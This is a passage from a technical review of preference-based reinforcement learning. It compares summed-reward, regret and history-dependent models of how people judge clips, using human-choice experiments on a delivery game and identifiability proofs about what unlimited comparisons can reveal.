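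This method still predicts choices from a plain sum of Markovian rewards. It uses the weights as a hint about where the reward probably lies, without assuming that people add up reward that way. Verma and Metcalf compared the method with PEBBLE, the plain-sum method on which they built it. Relative to an agent trained on the true reward, the average success rate rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on robot-arm tasks, and the average return rose from 0.48 to 0.59 on a set of locomotion tasks. Programs produced all the labels, so these gains show that the hint makes learning easier but don't show that it describes people. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that they assume the states that matter for prediction also matter to the person.

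Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use an expert's demonstration instead. For each step of a clip, the program finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ between them. The weight is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dᵢ/τ)

where the sum runs over the clip and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 0.7, which worked best in their tests, steps at distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 have weights of about 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. These weights do enter the score that predicts the choice, although the reward itself is Markovian.

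Gao and colleagues tested the method with one demonstration and 200 comparisons by experienced human annotators. The robot arm closed a box in 56.4% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70.0%, compared with 19.2% and 39.2% for Preference Transformer. Preference Transformer did not have the demonstration, so the two methods differed in more than their weights. However, another method that also used demonstrations succeeded in only 2.0% and 40.4% of attempts, so the demonstration does not explain the whole gain.

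These weights are odd as a model of people. If the robot drops the box, that step probably looks nothing like the expert's behaviour, so it gets a very small weight. The peak-end rule suggests that such a moment would dominate the rater's judgement, and Kim and colleagues found that the learned weight jumped when a simulated ant flipped onto its back. Gao and colleagues' method may work because it directs learning towards the steps that lead to success, even if raters pay close attention to failures.

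### Peaks and declines in human corrections

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested an idea loosely based on the peak-end rule, using data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, and who could step in to correct it. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 of their corrections to compare two accounts of what happens before a person steps in. In one, the robot's behaviour seems to get a little worse at every step. In the other, it seems to improve up to a peak and then get worse.

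Each account implies preferences between neighbouring moments, and Wang and Fitzgerald fitted a value function to these preferences much as one would to comparisons of clips. Steady decline did better on both tests. When the program used the fitted values to infer the person's goal, the mismatch with the true goal was 0.159 under steady decline and 0.239 under peak and drop. When it predicted how soon the person would step in, the average error was 0.94 seconds under steady decline and 1.11 seconds under peak and drop. The uncertainty ranges for goal inference overlap slightly, so the prediction result is clearer.

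This is only indirect evidence about the peak-end rule, which describes how people sum up an experience once it is over. A person can see steady decline in a clip and still judge it by its worst moment and its ending. People who correct a robot are deciding when to act, not choosing between two finished clips. The peak-and-drop account was also harder to fit because the program had to estimate where each peak was.

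### Whether a better fit means a better model of people

A history-dependent reward can fit more patterns of choice than a Markovian one because it is more flexible. Any rule that gives each clip a score can be rewritten as a plain sum of history-dependent rewards, where the reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the score. For example, if the score is the average of the peak and final discomfort ratings, the ratings 2, 5, 8, 4 give running scores of 2, 5, 8 and 6. The rewards are then 2, 3, 3 and −2, which add up to the final score of 6. Evidence can therefore count against a particular account of what people remember, but not against history-dependent rewards in general.

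Adding history to the state raises the same problem. If the state includes everything that has happened so far, every reward is Markovian, but hardly any state occurs twice, so the program has little basis for generalising from one clip to another. In practice, one therefore has to find a small summary of the past that is enough, such as whether the agent has the key or how many times Hopper has rotated.

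Flexible models can also perform worse than simpler ones when data are scarce. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues with 100 labels per task, Preference Transformer had a lower success rate than the Markovian plain sum on seven of eight robot-arm tasks, although two of the differences were tiny. On an object-sweeping task, it never succeeded, while the plain sum succeeded 40.4% of the time. A model closer to how people judge could still produce a worse agent if it needs more comparisons than people can provide.

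A pair of clips could test more directly whether people's judgements depend on history. Suppose a robot makes two loops from the same spot, one through a puddle and one past a charger. One clip shows the puddle first and the other shows the charger first. Both clips contain the same steps and end in the same state, so the undiscounted versions of the plain sum, regret and bootstrapped return all predict an even split, whatever the reward function. If people consistently preferred one order, they must be using history or unequal weights. Reversing the order of the loops in several pairs could help to show whether early events, late events or particular combinations affect the preference.

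Even if people follow the peak-end rule, an agent should perhaps not be trained to satisfy it. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the long cold-water trial as a mistake. They doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel instead. Early and colleagues raise the same issue for agents but leave it open. An agent that minimised the peak-end score would extend the episode 2, 5, 8 by another five minutes of discomfort at level 4, because this lowers the score from 8 to 6. An agent that used the rule only to infer discomfort from people's choices, and then minimised the total, would stop after the 8.

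## Which model fits human choices

Researchers can compare the models directly by teaching people a reward function, asking them to compare clips, and checking which model's score best predicts their answers. Knox and colleagues did this in 2022 with their delivery game, and their data are the main direct test of summed reward against regret.

### The delivery task

A van moves around a 10-by-10 grid, one square at a time. The rewards are as follows:

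| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving onto ordinary road | −1 |
| Moving onto brick | −2 |
| Coin on the square | +1 extra |
| Roadblock on the square | −1 extra |
| Reaching the destination | +50, and the game ends |
| Hitting a sheep | −50, and the game ends |

Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but a coin can at most cancel the cost of a move, so driving in circles is never profitable. If the van drives into a house or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is and still pays the cost of the road surface. The task has no randomness, and the best plan from every square is to reach the destination.

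Regret and the plain sum can disagree even about very short clips of this game. Suppose a van is on ordinary road, five moves from the destination. The last move adds 50 and each of the four before it subtracts 1, so the van's position is worth 46. One clip shows three moves towards the destination, and the other shows three moves away from it, with a coin on the last square.

| | Towards the destination | Away from it |
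|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Value of the last state | 49 | 43 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

The plain sum slightly favours driving away, while regret strongly favours driving towards the destination.

Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The instructions gave rewards in dollars and set the goal of making the most money. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then played the real map twice. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, choosing the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell". The analysis left out the "can't tell" answers.

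Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of the 143 participants for scoring too low on a test of the rules. They excluded another 35 for preferring a clip with a sheep collision to one without, which they took as a sign of confusion or inattention. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 choices, covering 1,245 different pairs of clips. The results therefore describe the third of participants who understood the game and paid attention.

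Knox and colleagues listed every possible three-move clip and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sampled pairs with a range of differences in partial return (summed reward) and state value, including many on which the two models disagree. This round supplied 1,437 of the choices. In a second round, they added pairs in which only one clip ended the game, or both ended it at different times. They added these pairs only to help a program learn rewards using the summed-reward model.

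### How well each model predicts the choices

Because the participants had learned the true rewards, Knox and colleagues could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. They only had to estimate how noisy the choices were, which they did by fitting one multiplier for the rewards under each model. They fitted it to nine tenths of the choices, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every choice had been in a test set. These were the average cross-entropy losses, where lower is better:

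| Model | Loss | Approximate probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to people's answers. The fitted mix combines partial return with the values of the first and last states, using weights estimated from the choices.

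Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. It lowered the loss by 0.120 compared with guessing, while partial return lowered it by 0.073. The difference of 0.047 per choice adds up to about 85 over 1,812 choices, which is large for two models with one fitted parameter each.

Neither model predicted individual choices well, partly because each "same" answer adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, even under a perfect model. Knox and colleagues chose the pairs before anyone had judged them, so their selection did not guarantee that the regret model would fit better. But it probably made the gap in fit larger than it would be for ordinary clips, on which the models agree more often.

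Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. When Knox and colleagues added a constant chance of a random answer to each model and estimated its size, the losses stayed the same to three decimal places. This may be because the filtering had already removed many careless participants. Models of contractors who face no such filter may still need the correction.

### The start and end of a clip

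Regret takes into account how much the van's position improves or worsens during the clip. If ΔV is the value of the last state minus the value of the first, the difference in regret between two clips is

regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) = [Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)] + [ΔV(σ₁) − ΔV(σ₂)]

In the example, the clip that moves towards the destination has a partial return 1 lower than the other clip's. Its ΔV is +3 and the other clip's is −3, so the difference in regret is −1 + 6 = 5.

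If people only add up the reward, ΔV should have no effect on their choices once the difference in partial return is fixed. Knox and colleagues tested this on pairs in which the first clip's partial return was lower by exactly 1, and separately on pairs in which it was lower by exactly 2. These were the only differences with more than 30 choices and enough variation in regret. In both groups, people chose the first clip more often when its ΔV was higher relative to the second clip's. The rank correlations were at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

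This is good evidence against the plain sum because it does not depend on the logistic rule or the estimate of noise. But the p-value probably overstates the certainty, because a standard test of this kind treats every choice as independent, but each person made about 36 of them.

The fitted mix shows how much each part of the clip matters. Its score is

score(σ) = w₁V∗(s₀) + w₂Σr + w₃V∗(sₙ)

Particular weights turn this formula into the simpler models. Expected return, in the table below, is the bootstrapped return with optimal state values.

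| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the choices | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

Knox and colleagues scaled the fitted weights so that the largest is 1. The end value counts for almost as much as the reward in the clip. The start value counts for about half as much as the regret model predicts, so the participants' choices fall about midway between regret and expected return.

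The weights before scaling were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, and their size indicates how noisy the choices were. In the coin example, the clip towards the destination has an end value 6 higher and a partial return 1 lower than the other clip. The difference in score is 0.32 × 6 − 0.34 × 1 = 1.58, so the mix predicts that 83% of people would choose it. In the earlier corridor example, where regret without a fitted multiplier predicted 98% for the steps towards the goal, these weights would predict 78%.

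A start weight of about half could mean that everyone gives the start value some weight, or that some people follow the regret model while others ignore where the clip began. Knox and colleagues pooled all the participants, so the average doesn't show which is true. They also report no margin of error for the weights and no prediction loss for expected return. So regret clearly describes these choices better than the plain sum does, but it may be no better than expected return.

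The start weight of −0.53 is evidence against Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, which gives the first state's value no separate role, but the weight could partly reflect errors in how people value the end state. The bootstrapped return allows for such errors, whereas the mix uses the correct optimal values. The start and end of a three-move clip often have similar values, so some of people's error about the end could show up as a weight on the start.

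### How the experiment may have encouraged regret

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed the 2022 procedure in one of their experiments and described the teaching in more detail. While participants practised, the screen showed their score so far, the best possible score from the start, and the best score still possible after the moves they had made. It also showed the difference between the last two, which is the regret of the route so far, under the label "opportunity cost".

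When the participants later compared clips, they were asked "Which shows better behavior?", which encourages people to judge the driving instead of the earnings. The control group in this experiment, which saw no statistics while comparing clips, probably consisted of the 2022 participants. It had 50 people (42 in one round and 8 in another), the same total as in 2022, and made almost the same number of choices. If so, the people in the main test had learned what regret was before answering a question that encouraged them to judge by it.

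The stated goal may have had a similar effect. Someone who knows the aim is to make the most money has a reason to care about the $50 at the destination, even if the clip ends before the van gets there. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip. The same person might well look ahead in the van experiment and add up rewards in the other.

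The experimenters also had to tell the participants what the reward was, because calculating the regret of a clip requires knowing the reward. The test therefore shows how people use a reward they have learned, but not whether their own preferences, about how a robot should behave, for example, come from a reward for each step at all.

### Later control groups

Three more control groups in the work of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues help with several of these problems. Nobody taught these people to follow a particular model, and the question was the more neutral "Which path do you prefer?" According to the detailed description of the interface, the practice screen showed only the score so far, which should encourage people to add up rewards, if it has any effect. (The main text instead says that one of these groups had the same training as the earlier participants.)

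The selection of clips was also more ordinary. In 428 of the 500 pairs for the delivery game, both clips consisted of three random moves. In the other 72, one clip ended the game early. The table shows how often people's choices matched the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret:

| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, 2022 procedure | 50 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
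| Delivery game, first new group | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery game, second new group | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Space game | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

The two new delivery groups had the same instructions and judged pairs from the same set, so the second is a close replication of the first. Regret was ahead by 15 percentage points in both. The space group learned the delivery game first and then a game with different rewards: −5 for an ordinary move, −15 for an asteroid field and −100 for a failure. Regret was still ahead by 13 percentage points.

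The regret model's advantage therefore does not seem to depend on the deliberate selection of pairs or the question about behaviour. If the description of the interface is right, the advantage does not depend on the display of opportunity cost either. The evidence still comes from very few people and the same line of research. Filtering also removed 9 of the 19 people recruited for the first new delivery group and 11 of the 20 recruited for the second.

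The percentages may make partial return look worse than it is if ties count as errors. Three moves along ordinary road in any direction give a total reward of −3, so two clips often tie. But if people do prefer one of the tied clips, partial return leaves out something that affects their choices.

In all three new groups, the two clips in each pair started on the same square, so regret and expected return make the same predictions. The results confirm that people care where a clip ends but don't show whether they care where it starts. The only evidence about the start comes from the 2022 participants, who had probably seen the best possible score from the start on their practice screens. Their start weight of about half may therefore partly reflect how they learned the game.

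### Decisions or outcomes

Another control group of ten people judged clips from the delivery game with tunnels. Regret and change in expected return can differ in this game because regret depends only on the decisions, while change in expected return depends on the outcome. In data from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, change in expected return matched 67.8% of this group's choices and regret matched 65.9%.

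There were at most 500 choices, so the difference is no more than nine or ten of them. Many pairs of random clips probably don't involve a tunnel, and the two models agree on those pairs. The result is compatible with people judging decisions, outcomes or both, so the claim that people give credit for a good decision with an unlucky result remains largely untested.

### What three-move clips cannot separate

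People may also use a simpler rule than any of these models, such as checking whether the van is getting closer to its destination. The tests calculate regret from the exact best route, which participants could not easily work out. But in this grid the value of a square depends heavily on its distance from the destination, so someone following the simpler rule will often make the choices that regret predicts. Knox and colleagues did not include this rule among the models they compared. Telling the two apart would require pairs in which the direct route is a bad one, for instance because it crosses a lot of brick.

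Regret assumes perfect driving after the clip ends, but people may have a less capable driver in mind. Dandekar and colleagues found that a video of a crash made people more cautious in their choices about a self-driving car. The delivery participants had just driven the van themselves, so they may have imagined a driver about as good as they were. On a small grid, the values for a competent driver and a perfect one are probably close, so the difference is hard to detect in these data.

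Discounting is hard to detect too. With γ = 0.95, the three moves have weights of 1, 0.95 and 0.90. If two clips differ only in whether the van collects a coin on the first move or the third, discounting makes their partial returns differ by about 0.10. With the fitted weight of 0.34, this raises the predicted preference for the earlier coin from 50% to 50.8%. A 95% margin of error as small as that effect would require about 14,000 comparisons of such clips.

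The large rewards at the end of the game are more useful for this purpose. Suppose one van hits a sheep on its first move, and another does so on its third move after two moves along ordinary road:

| Score | Immediate collision | Later collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −50 | −52 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.95 | −50 | −47.1 |

The plain sum is higher for the immediate collision because it saves fuel, while the discounted sum is higher for the later one. The second round of the 2022 study included pairs of clips that ended at different times, so its data might be used to test which sum better fits human choices. Knox and colleagues did not report such a test, and they used no discount when they compared models.

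The delivery data also cannot show whether regret fits human choices better than models in which judgements depend on history. Knox and colleagues did not include such models, and history matters little in the game. Coins stay in place, so earlier moves do not change what a later move earns. If a clip ends at the destination or a sheep, its most intense moment is also its last, so the peak-end rule would often predict the same choice as regret. Kim and colleagues collected human labels for Preference Transformer, but they used other tasks and longer clips, and did not compare the model with regret.

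### Signs of anticipated reward

In the robotics experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the learned reward seems to have favoured behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. But a program compared the segments by adding up the rewards in each, so the effect must have come from how the learned reward was fitted to those comparisons.

Suppose, for example, that a robot always leans forward just before a step that earns 2, so nearly every clip contains both movements or neither. A reward of 0 for leaning and 2 for the step gives these clips the same sums as a reward of 1 for each. Comparing the clips therefore hardly distinguishes the two reward functions, and the fitted reward may assign some of the step's value to leaning.

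On Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained on human answers did much better than agents trained on the program's answers. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to having told the raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. Staying upright helps the robot later, but the raters were following an instruction, so their choices do not show that they were looking ahead.

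The Enduro raters gave credit for progress towards overtaking, which is a better hint. This fits the large weight on end value in the delivery data, since a car about to overtake is in a good position. But the raters may also have seen getting closer as good in itself, and summed reward can account for that if each bit of progress is rewarded. Christiano and colleagues measured how well the trained agents played and did not test which score best predicted the raters' choices. The human result for each game also came from a single training run, so Enduro is weak evidence about how people judge clips.

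## What unlimited comparisons could reveal

People's choices can fit a preference model well and still reveal little about their rewards, if very different rewards would lead to the same choices. Besides asking which model people do follow, Knox and colleagues therefore asked which model we would want them to follow if we could choose. They approached this second question with proofs instead of human data.

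Their criterion is identifiability. Suppose a person follows some preference model and compares every possible pair of n-step segments infinitely many times. A program given the model then searches for a reward function and a discount factor that fit the choices perfectly. The model is identifiable if, for every task and every n, every perfect fit has the same optimal policies as the person's true reward and discount factor. The learned reward can differ from the true one, since doubling every reward, for example, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

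Unlimited comparisons would show exactly how often the person prefers each segment to every other. If two reward functions fit these frequencies equally well, more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

### Why regret reveals the best actions

Knox and colleagues proved that regret is identifiable. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. A person who follows the model chooses the segment with less regret more than half the time, so unlimited choices let the program rank all the segments. The segments tied for first are exactly those with zero regret.

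Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, because the data include every segment and an agent that takes an optimal action can go on acting optimally. The top of the ranking therefore shows which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that fits the choices must produce the same ranking, so it has the same optimal policies. In the corridor, for example, the one-step segments that move towards the goal all tie for first, and the ones that move away rank below them.

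This proof requires only that the person favours the segment with less regret and chooses either one equally often when regret is equal. It therefore holds without the logistic rule, even for someone who never makes a mistake. The proof fails for summed reward because the segments with the highest sums do not always contain the best decisions.

### Choices without mistakes

Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing gives −10. If winning gives 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If winning gives 9, it is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should play safe.

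A person who adds up rewards and never makes a mistake ranks the winning clip above the safe clip, and the safe clip above the losing clip, whether winning gives 11 or 9. Their choices therefore cannot show whether the agent should gamble. A person who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips, even the losing one, to the safe clip if winning gives 11, but prefers the safe clip to both if winning gives 9.

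Change in expected return has the same weakness as summed reward here, because it also ranks the clips by their outcomes.

The problem can arise even without chance. Suppose a robot can leave a building through a nearby door, for a reward of −10, or take two steps to a door further away. The longer way is better if each step has a reward of −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each step has a reward of −6, for a total of −12. In both cases, a one-step clip of the longer way has a higher reward than a clip of the robot using the nearby door, so the ranking is the same. Two-step clips would solve the problem here, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for any fixed clip length by making the detour longer.

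The rate of mistakes can supply the missing information. Under the logistic rule, a person picks the safe clip over the winning one about 17 times in a million if winning gives 11, and about 123 times in a million if it gives 9. With unlimited data, the program could tell the two rates apart. In practice, people might press the wrong button once in a thousand choices, and even slight variation in that rate from pair to pair would hide the difference.

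Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for a method to depend on such a specific pattern of mistakes, especially since researchers usually include noise in these models to represent human error.

### A constant added to every step

Comparisons based on summed reward can also fail to distinguish rewards that lead to different behaviour, even if people's mistakes follow the logistic rule exactly. In the corridor, an agent heads for the goal if each step has a reward of −1 but avoids it if each step has +1, as in the positive circuits problem that Knox and Stone described. Under either reward, any two clips of two steps have equal sums, so a person who adds up rewards chooses each clip half the time.

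Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the score of an n-step segment by cn, which cancels when the two segments being compared have the same length. The optimal policies stay the same if every episode has the same length or continues forever, but they can change if the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer travellers' preferences from their routes and activities, gives much the same condition for when a constant is harmless.

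Regret does not have this problem, because changing the constant changes which actions are optimal. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal and γ = 0.9, which keeps the value of walking forever finite:

| Reward per step | Regret of entering the goal | Regret of turning back |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.71 |
| +1 | 9 | 0 |

With +1 per step, walking forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while entering the goal is worth 1. So a person who judges by regret would prefer opposite clips in the two cases.

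### Ways to settle the constant

Researchers who use summed reward can determine the constant in several ways, each of which adds an assumption about the task. Knox and colleagues give the agent a reward of 0 for every step after the task ends, and include clips that end early. Suppose that in one three-step clip the agent reaches the goal on its first move and then gets no reward for two steps, while in another it makes three moves along the corridor. At −1 per step, the sums are −1 and −3, so the person picks the first clip 88% of the time. At +1 per step, the sums are 1 and 3, and that falls to 12%.

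In their experiments with tasks that end, summed reward performed extremely badly without such clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added 50 pairs labelled by a program to their human datasets to compensate for the same problem.

This repair assumes that the person also values the time after the end at 0. Someone watching a delivery robot might instead think about the next delivery it could make. If they value each of the two remaining steps at 2, the first clip scores 3 and the second still scores −3. To explain the gap of 6, a program that assumes 0 after the end has to learn a reward of −3 per step instead of −1. The agent would then hurry more, which is right only if it can start another delivery.

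Fixing the length of every episode also makes the constant harmless. Christiano and colleagues did this by replacing early endings with penalties, such as one for a robot falling over. The designer then has to decide what happens after the agent reaches the goal. If the agent waits there until time runs out, people can compare waiting with walking, and their choices show which is better. If the agent returns to the start, the task becomes reaching the goal as often as possible.

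Other methods set the constant by how they fit the reward. Normalisation, which Christiano and colleagues also used, shifts the learned rewards to average 0. Suppose half the steps in the data are on ordinary road, with a reward of −1, and half are on brick, with a reward of −2. After the shift, ordinary road has a reward of +0.5 and brick has −0.5, so an agent gets more reward by circling on ordinary road forever than by ending the episode.

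Some later methods keep every reward between two limits or penalise large rewards, which also favours some constants over others for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. Knox and colleagues point out that the papers introducing these methods did not discuss the assumptions behind them, and advise researchers to explain how their choice affects the optimal policies.

### The discount factor

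One-step clips cannot reveal the discount factor, γ, of a person who adds up rewards. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now and finish, or take 0 now and 6 on the next step. Waiting is worth 5.4 if γ = 0.9 and 4.8 if γ = 0.8, so the best action depends on γ. But the one-step clips have rewards of 5, 0 and 6 in both cases, so the person makes the same choices between them.

A person who judges by regret counts the later reward even though the clip does not show it. With γ = 0.9, taking the 5 has a regret of 0.4 and waiting has a regret of 0. With γ = 0.8, taking the 5 has a regret of 0 and waiting has a regret of 0.2, so the preference reverses.

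Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that the designer can also avoid the problem if the learned numbers are actually optimal advantages. The best action in every state then has an advantage of 0, so the best possible future is also worth 0, with or without discounting.

Economists face a similar problem when they infer what people value from a series of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that economists often assume the discount factor is known, although Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that they can recover it if they restrict the rewards in certain ways. According to the review, a model with the wrong rewards can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do in new circumstances.

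Non-exponential discounting creates a harder problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that the actions of people who discount this way do not, in general, reveal enough to identify the correct optimal policy. In its example, the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on successive steps, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising has a weight of 1 and the benefits 1/2, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the person goes home.

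That result is about actions, but comparisons can also conflict in this example. A person who scored clips with these weights would prefer the full plan to going home in clips that begin at the start, but would prefer going home to exercising in clips that begin at the gym. Unlimited comparisons would reveal both preferences, but no policy could satisfy both. The designer would have to decide which one the agent should follow.

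### What noise and lotteries can recover

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, if people compare segments by summed reward with logistic noise, unlimited comparisons can determine the reward of every possible transition exactly.

This is consistent with Knox and colleagues' result because the assumptions are different. Skalse and colleagues let the person compare segments of different lengths, including an empty segment with a score of 0. They also take the discount factor as given and set the reward after the end of a task to 0. Comparing a single step with an empty segment then determines the constant, since the person picks the step 27% of the time if its reward is −1 and 73% of the time if it is +1. It is less clear how a real person would compare a clip with an empty segment.

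They also worked out what other kinds of comparison reveal. The table leaves out rewards for transitions that cannot happen or that the agent cannot reach:

| What the person compares | What remains unknown | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with logistic noise | Nothing | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with logistic noise | Some potential shaping | Yes |
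| Segments of any length, without mistakes | The scale, and sometimes more | Not always |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without mistakes | The scale and some potential shaping | Yes |

Choices with logistic noise can therefore reveal more than perfect choices, which show only the order of the scores. With noise, the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart the scores are. In some tasks, perfect choices can't reveal any change to the rewards that keeps their order and leaves zeros at zero, such as changing the winning reward from 11 to 9.

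Lotteries provide the missing information without relying on mistakes. The person compares the safe option with the whole gamble, not just with a win, and takes the gamble if winning gives 11 but not if it gives 9. Varying the chance of winning reveals even more. The person is indifferent at a chance of 10/21 (about 48%) if winning gives 11, and 10/19 (about 53%) if it gives 9. Comparisons based on regret also provide this information, because an action's regret depends on all its possible outcomes, not only the one in the clip.

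Skalse and colleagues stress that the results for noisy choices depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows what can happen when that form is uncertain. In its model, the log-odds of a choice are the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default leaning towards one option. A 73% preference has log-odds of 1. With no default leaning, this could come from a reward difference of 1 with full attention, or a difference of 4 with a quarter of the attention. It could also come from a difference of −1 with full attention and a default of 2, so that the person usually picks the option with the lower reward. More comparisons would measure the 73% more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

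Learning the model of the person from the same data does not remove the difficulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a program inferring both the reward and the person's way of choosing from the same behaviour will always be left with some unsatisfactory explanations, even if it gives more weight to simple ones.

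A method can avoid assumptions about noise by using only the order of the choices. One approach in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this by treating the preferences as noiseless and finding the reward with a linear program. But if the person adds up rewards, such a method cannot distinguish the winning reward of 11 from that of 9.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that several rewards may fit the data and choose whatever does best under the worst-case reward. In the gamble, perfect choices show only that the winning reward is above 0. The gamble's average return could therefore be barely above −5, so an agent that maximises its worst-case average return would play safe. Playing safe forgoes an average of 0.5 if winning gives 11, but 45 if it gives 100.

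Allowing people to say that two clips are incomparable adds information but also creates new ambiguities. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats this answer as a sign that the person has several conflicting goals, such as speed and safety. In the paper's model, a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences between the clips across the goals, while incomparability depends on how spread out those differences are.

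With three goals, differences of 3, 0 and 0 between two clips have the same sum and spread as differences of about 2.73, 1 and −0.73. The model predicts the same answers in both cases, even though in the second case one clip is better on two goals and worse on the third. Even unlimited answers may therefore not show whether one clip is at least as good as another on every goal.

### What the guarantee for regret requires

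The proof for regret assumes that the person can already recognise good decisions. If someone can rank every segment of a chess game by regret, the segments they rank highest contain the best move in every position, so the program can recover the optimal policy from their choices. A person who adds up rewards only has to recognise a win, and the program can work out the moves that lead to one.

The theorem therefore does not resolve Marklund and Van Roy's objection that people often do not know the best policy. In 2026, Assmus and colleagues likewise wrote that the regret model's main assumption is that people can know or estimate the advantages.

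The guarantee also applies only to the environment where the person judged the segments. Skalse and colleagues proved that any data computed from action values, such as Q∗, can leave the reward too uncertain to use safely in an environment where the same actions have different effects. This includes regret, because it is computed from optimal advantages, which come from Q∗.

Suppose an action ends the task in a garage or a yard with equal probability. The reward might be 4 in the garage and 0 in the yard, or 2 in both. The average is 2 either way, so every regret is the same. Another action always gives 3, so it is the better choice. If the environment then changes so that the first action always leads to the garage, that action becomes the best one if the garage gives 4, but not if it gives 2. Before the change, a person who judged by regret would have made the same choices under either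 set of rewards, while a person who added up rewards would have preferred the garage clip to the yard clip only if the rewards were 4 and 0.

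## What happens when reward is learned under the wrong model

A preference model that can identify the best behaviour from unlimited comparisons may still do badly with a few hundred. In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested the summed-reward and regret models on limited data, first with choices generated by a program and then with human choices from their delivery game. The regret model did better overall, but the summed-reward model also produced good agents in many cases, including when it was trained on the choices of people who did not seem to be adding up rewards.

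### Learning from a limited number of choices

For the first test, Knox and colleagues generated 100 delivery maps with different sizes, layouts and rewards. On each map, a program drew pairs of random three-move clips and labelled the same pairs twice, once by summed reward and once by regret. It then fitted a reward function to each set of labels, using the model that had produced them, and computed the best policy for the fitted reward. The policy's score came from the true reward, on a scale where 0 is as good as moving at random and 1 is optimal. Knox and colleagues counted a score above 0.9 as near-optimal. The table shows the number of maps, out of 100, on which each model led to a near-optimal policy:

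| Comparisons | Regret | Plain sum | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 39 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 10 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 1 |

The difference in scores was statistically significant in all but three comparisons across the sizes tested. Because each model learned from choices that fitted it perfectly, this result shows how useful choices would be if people followed that model. It is not evidence about which model people follow.

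Longer clips reduced the gap between summed reward and regret. In a separate test on 30 maps, summed reward improved as the clips grew from 1 step to 20. When choices between 20-step clips were noiseless, summed reward did about as well as regret. One likely reason is that a longer clip shows more of a decision's consequences, which summed reward can't otherwise take into account.

Regret's advantage over summed reward was larger when outcomes depended on chance. Knox and colleagues made maps on which the agent could end the task safely for a reward of 50 or enter a risky square, where it was equally likely to win or lose. When winning gave 1,000 and losing gave −50, the gamble was worth 475 on average. Even with 3,000 comparisons, learning with summed reward did not produce a near-optimal policy on any of the ten maps with these rewards, while learning with regret did on all of them. Under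 the logistic rule, the frequency of mistakes could in principle reveal how much more reward winning gives than playing safe. But the difference is 950, so the probability of a mistake is about e^(−950), and no real dataset would contain one.

### Learning from human choices

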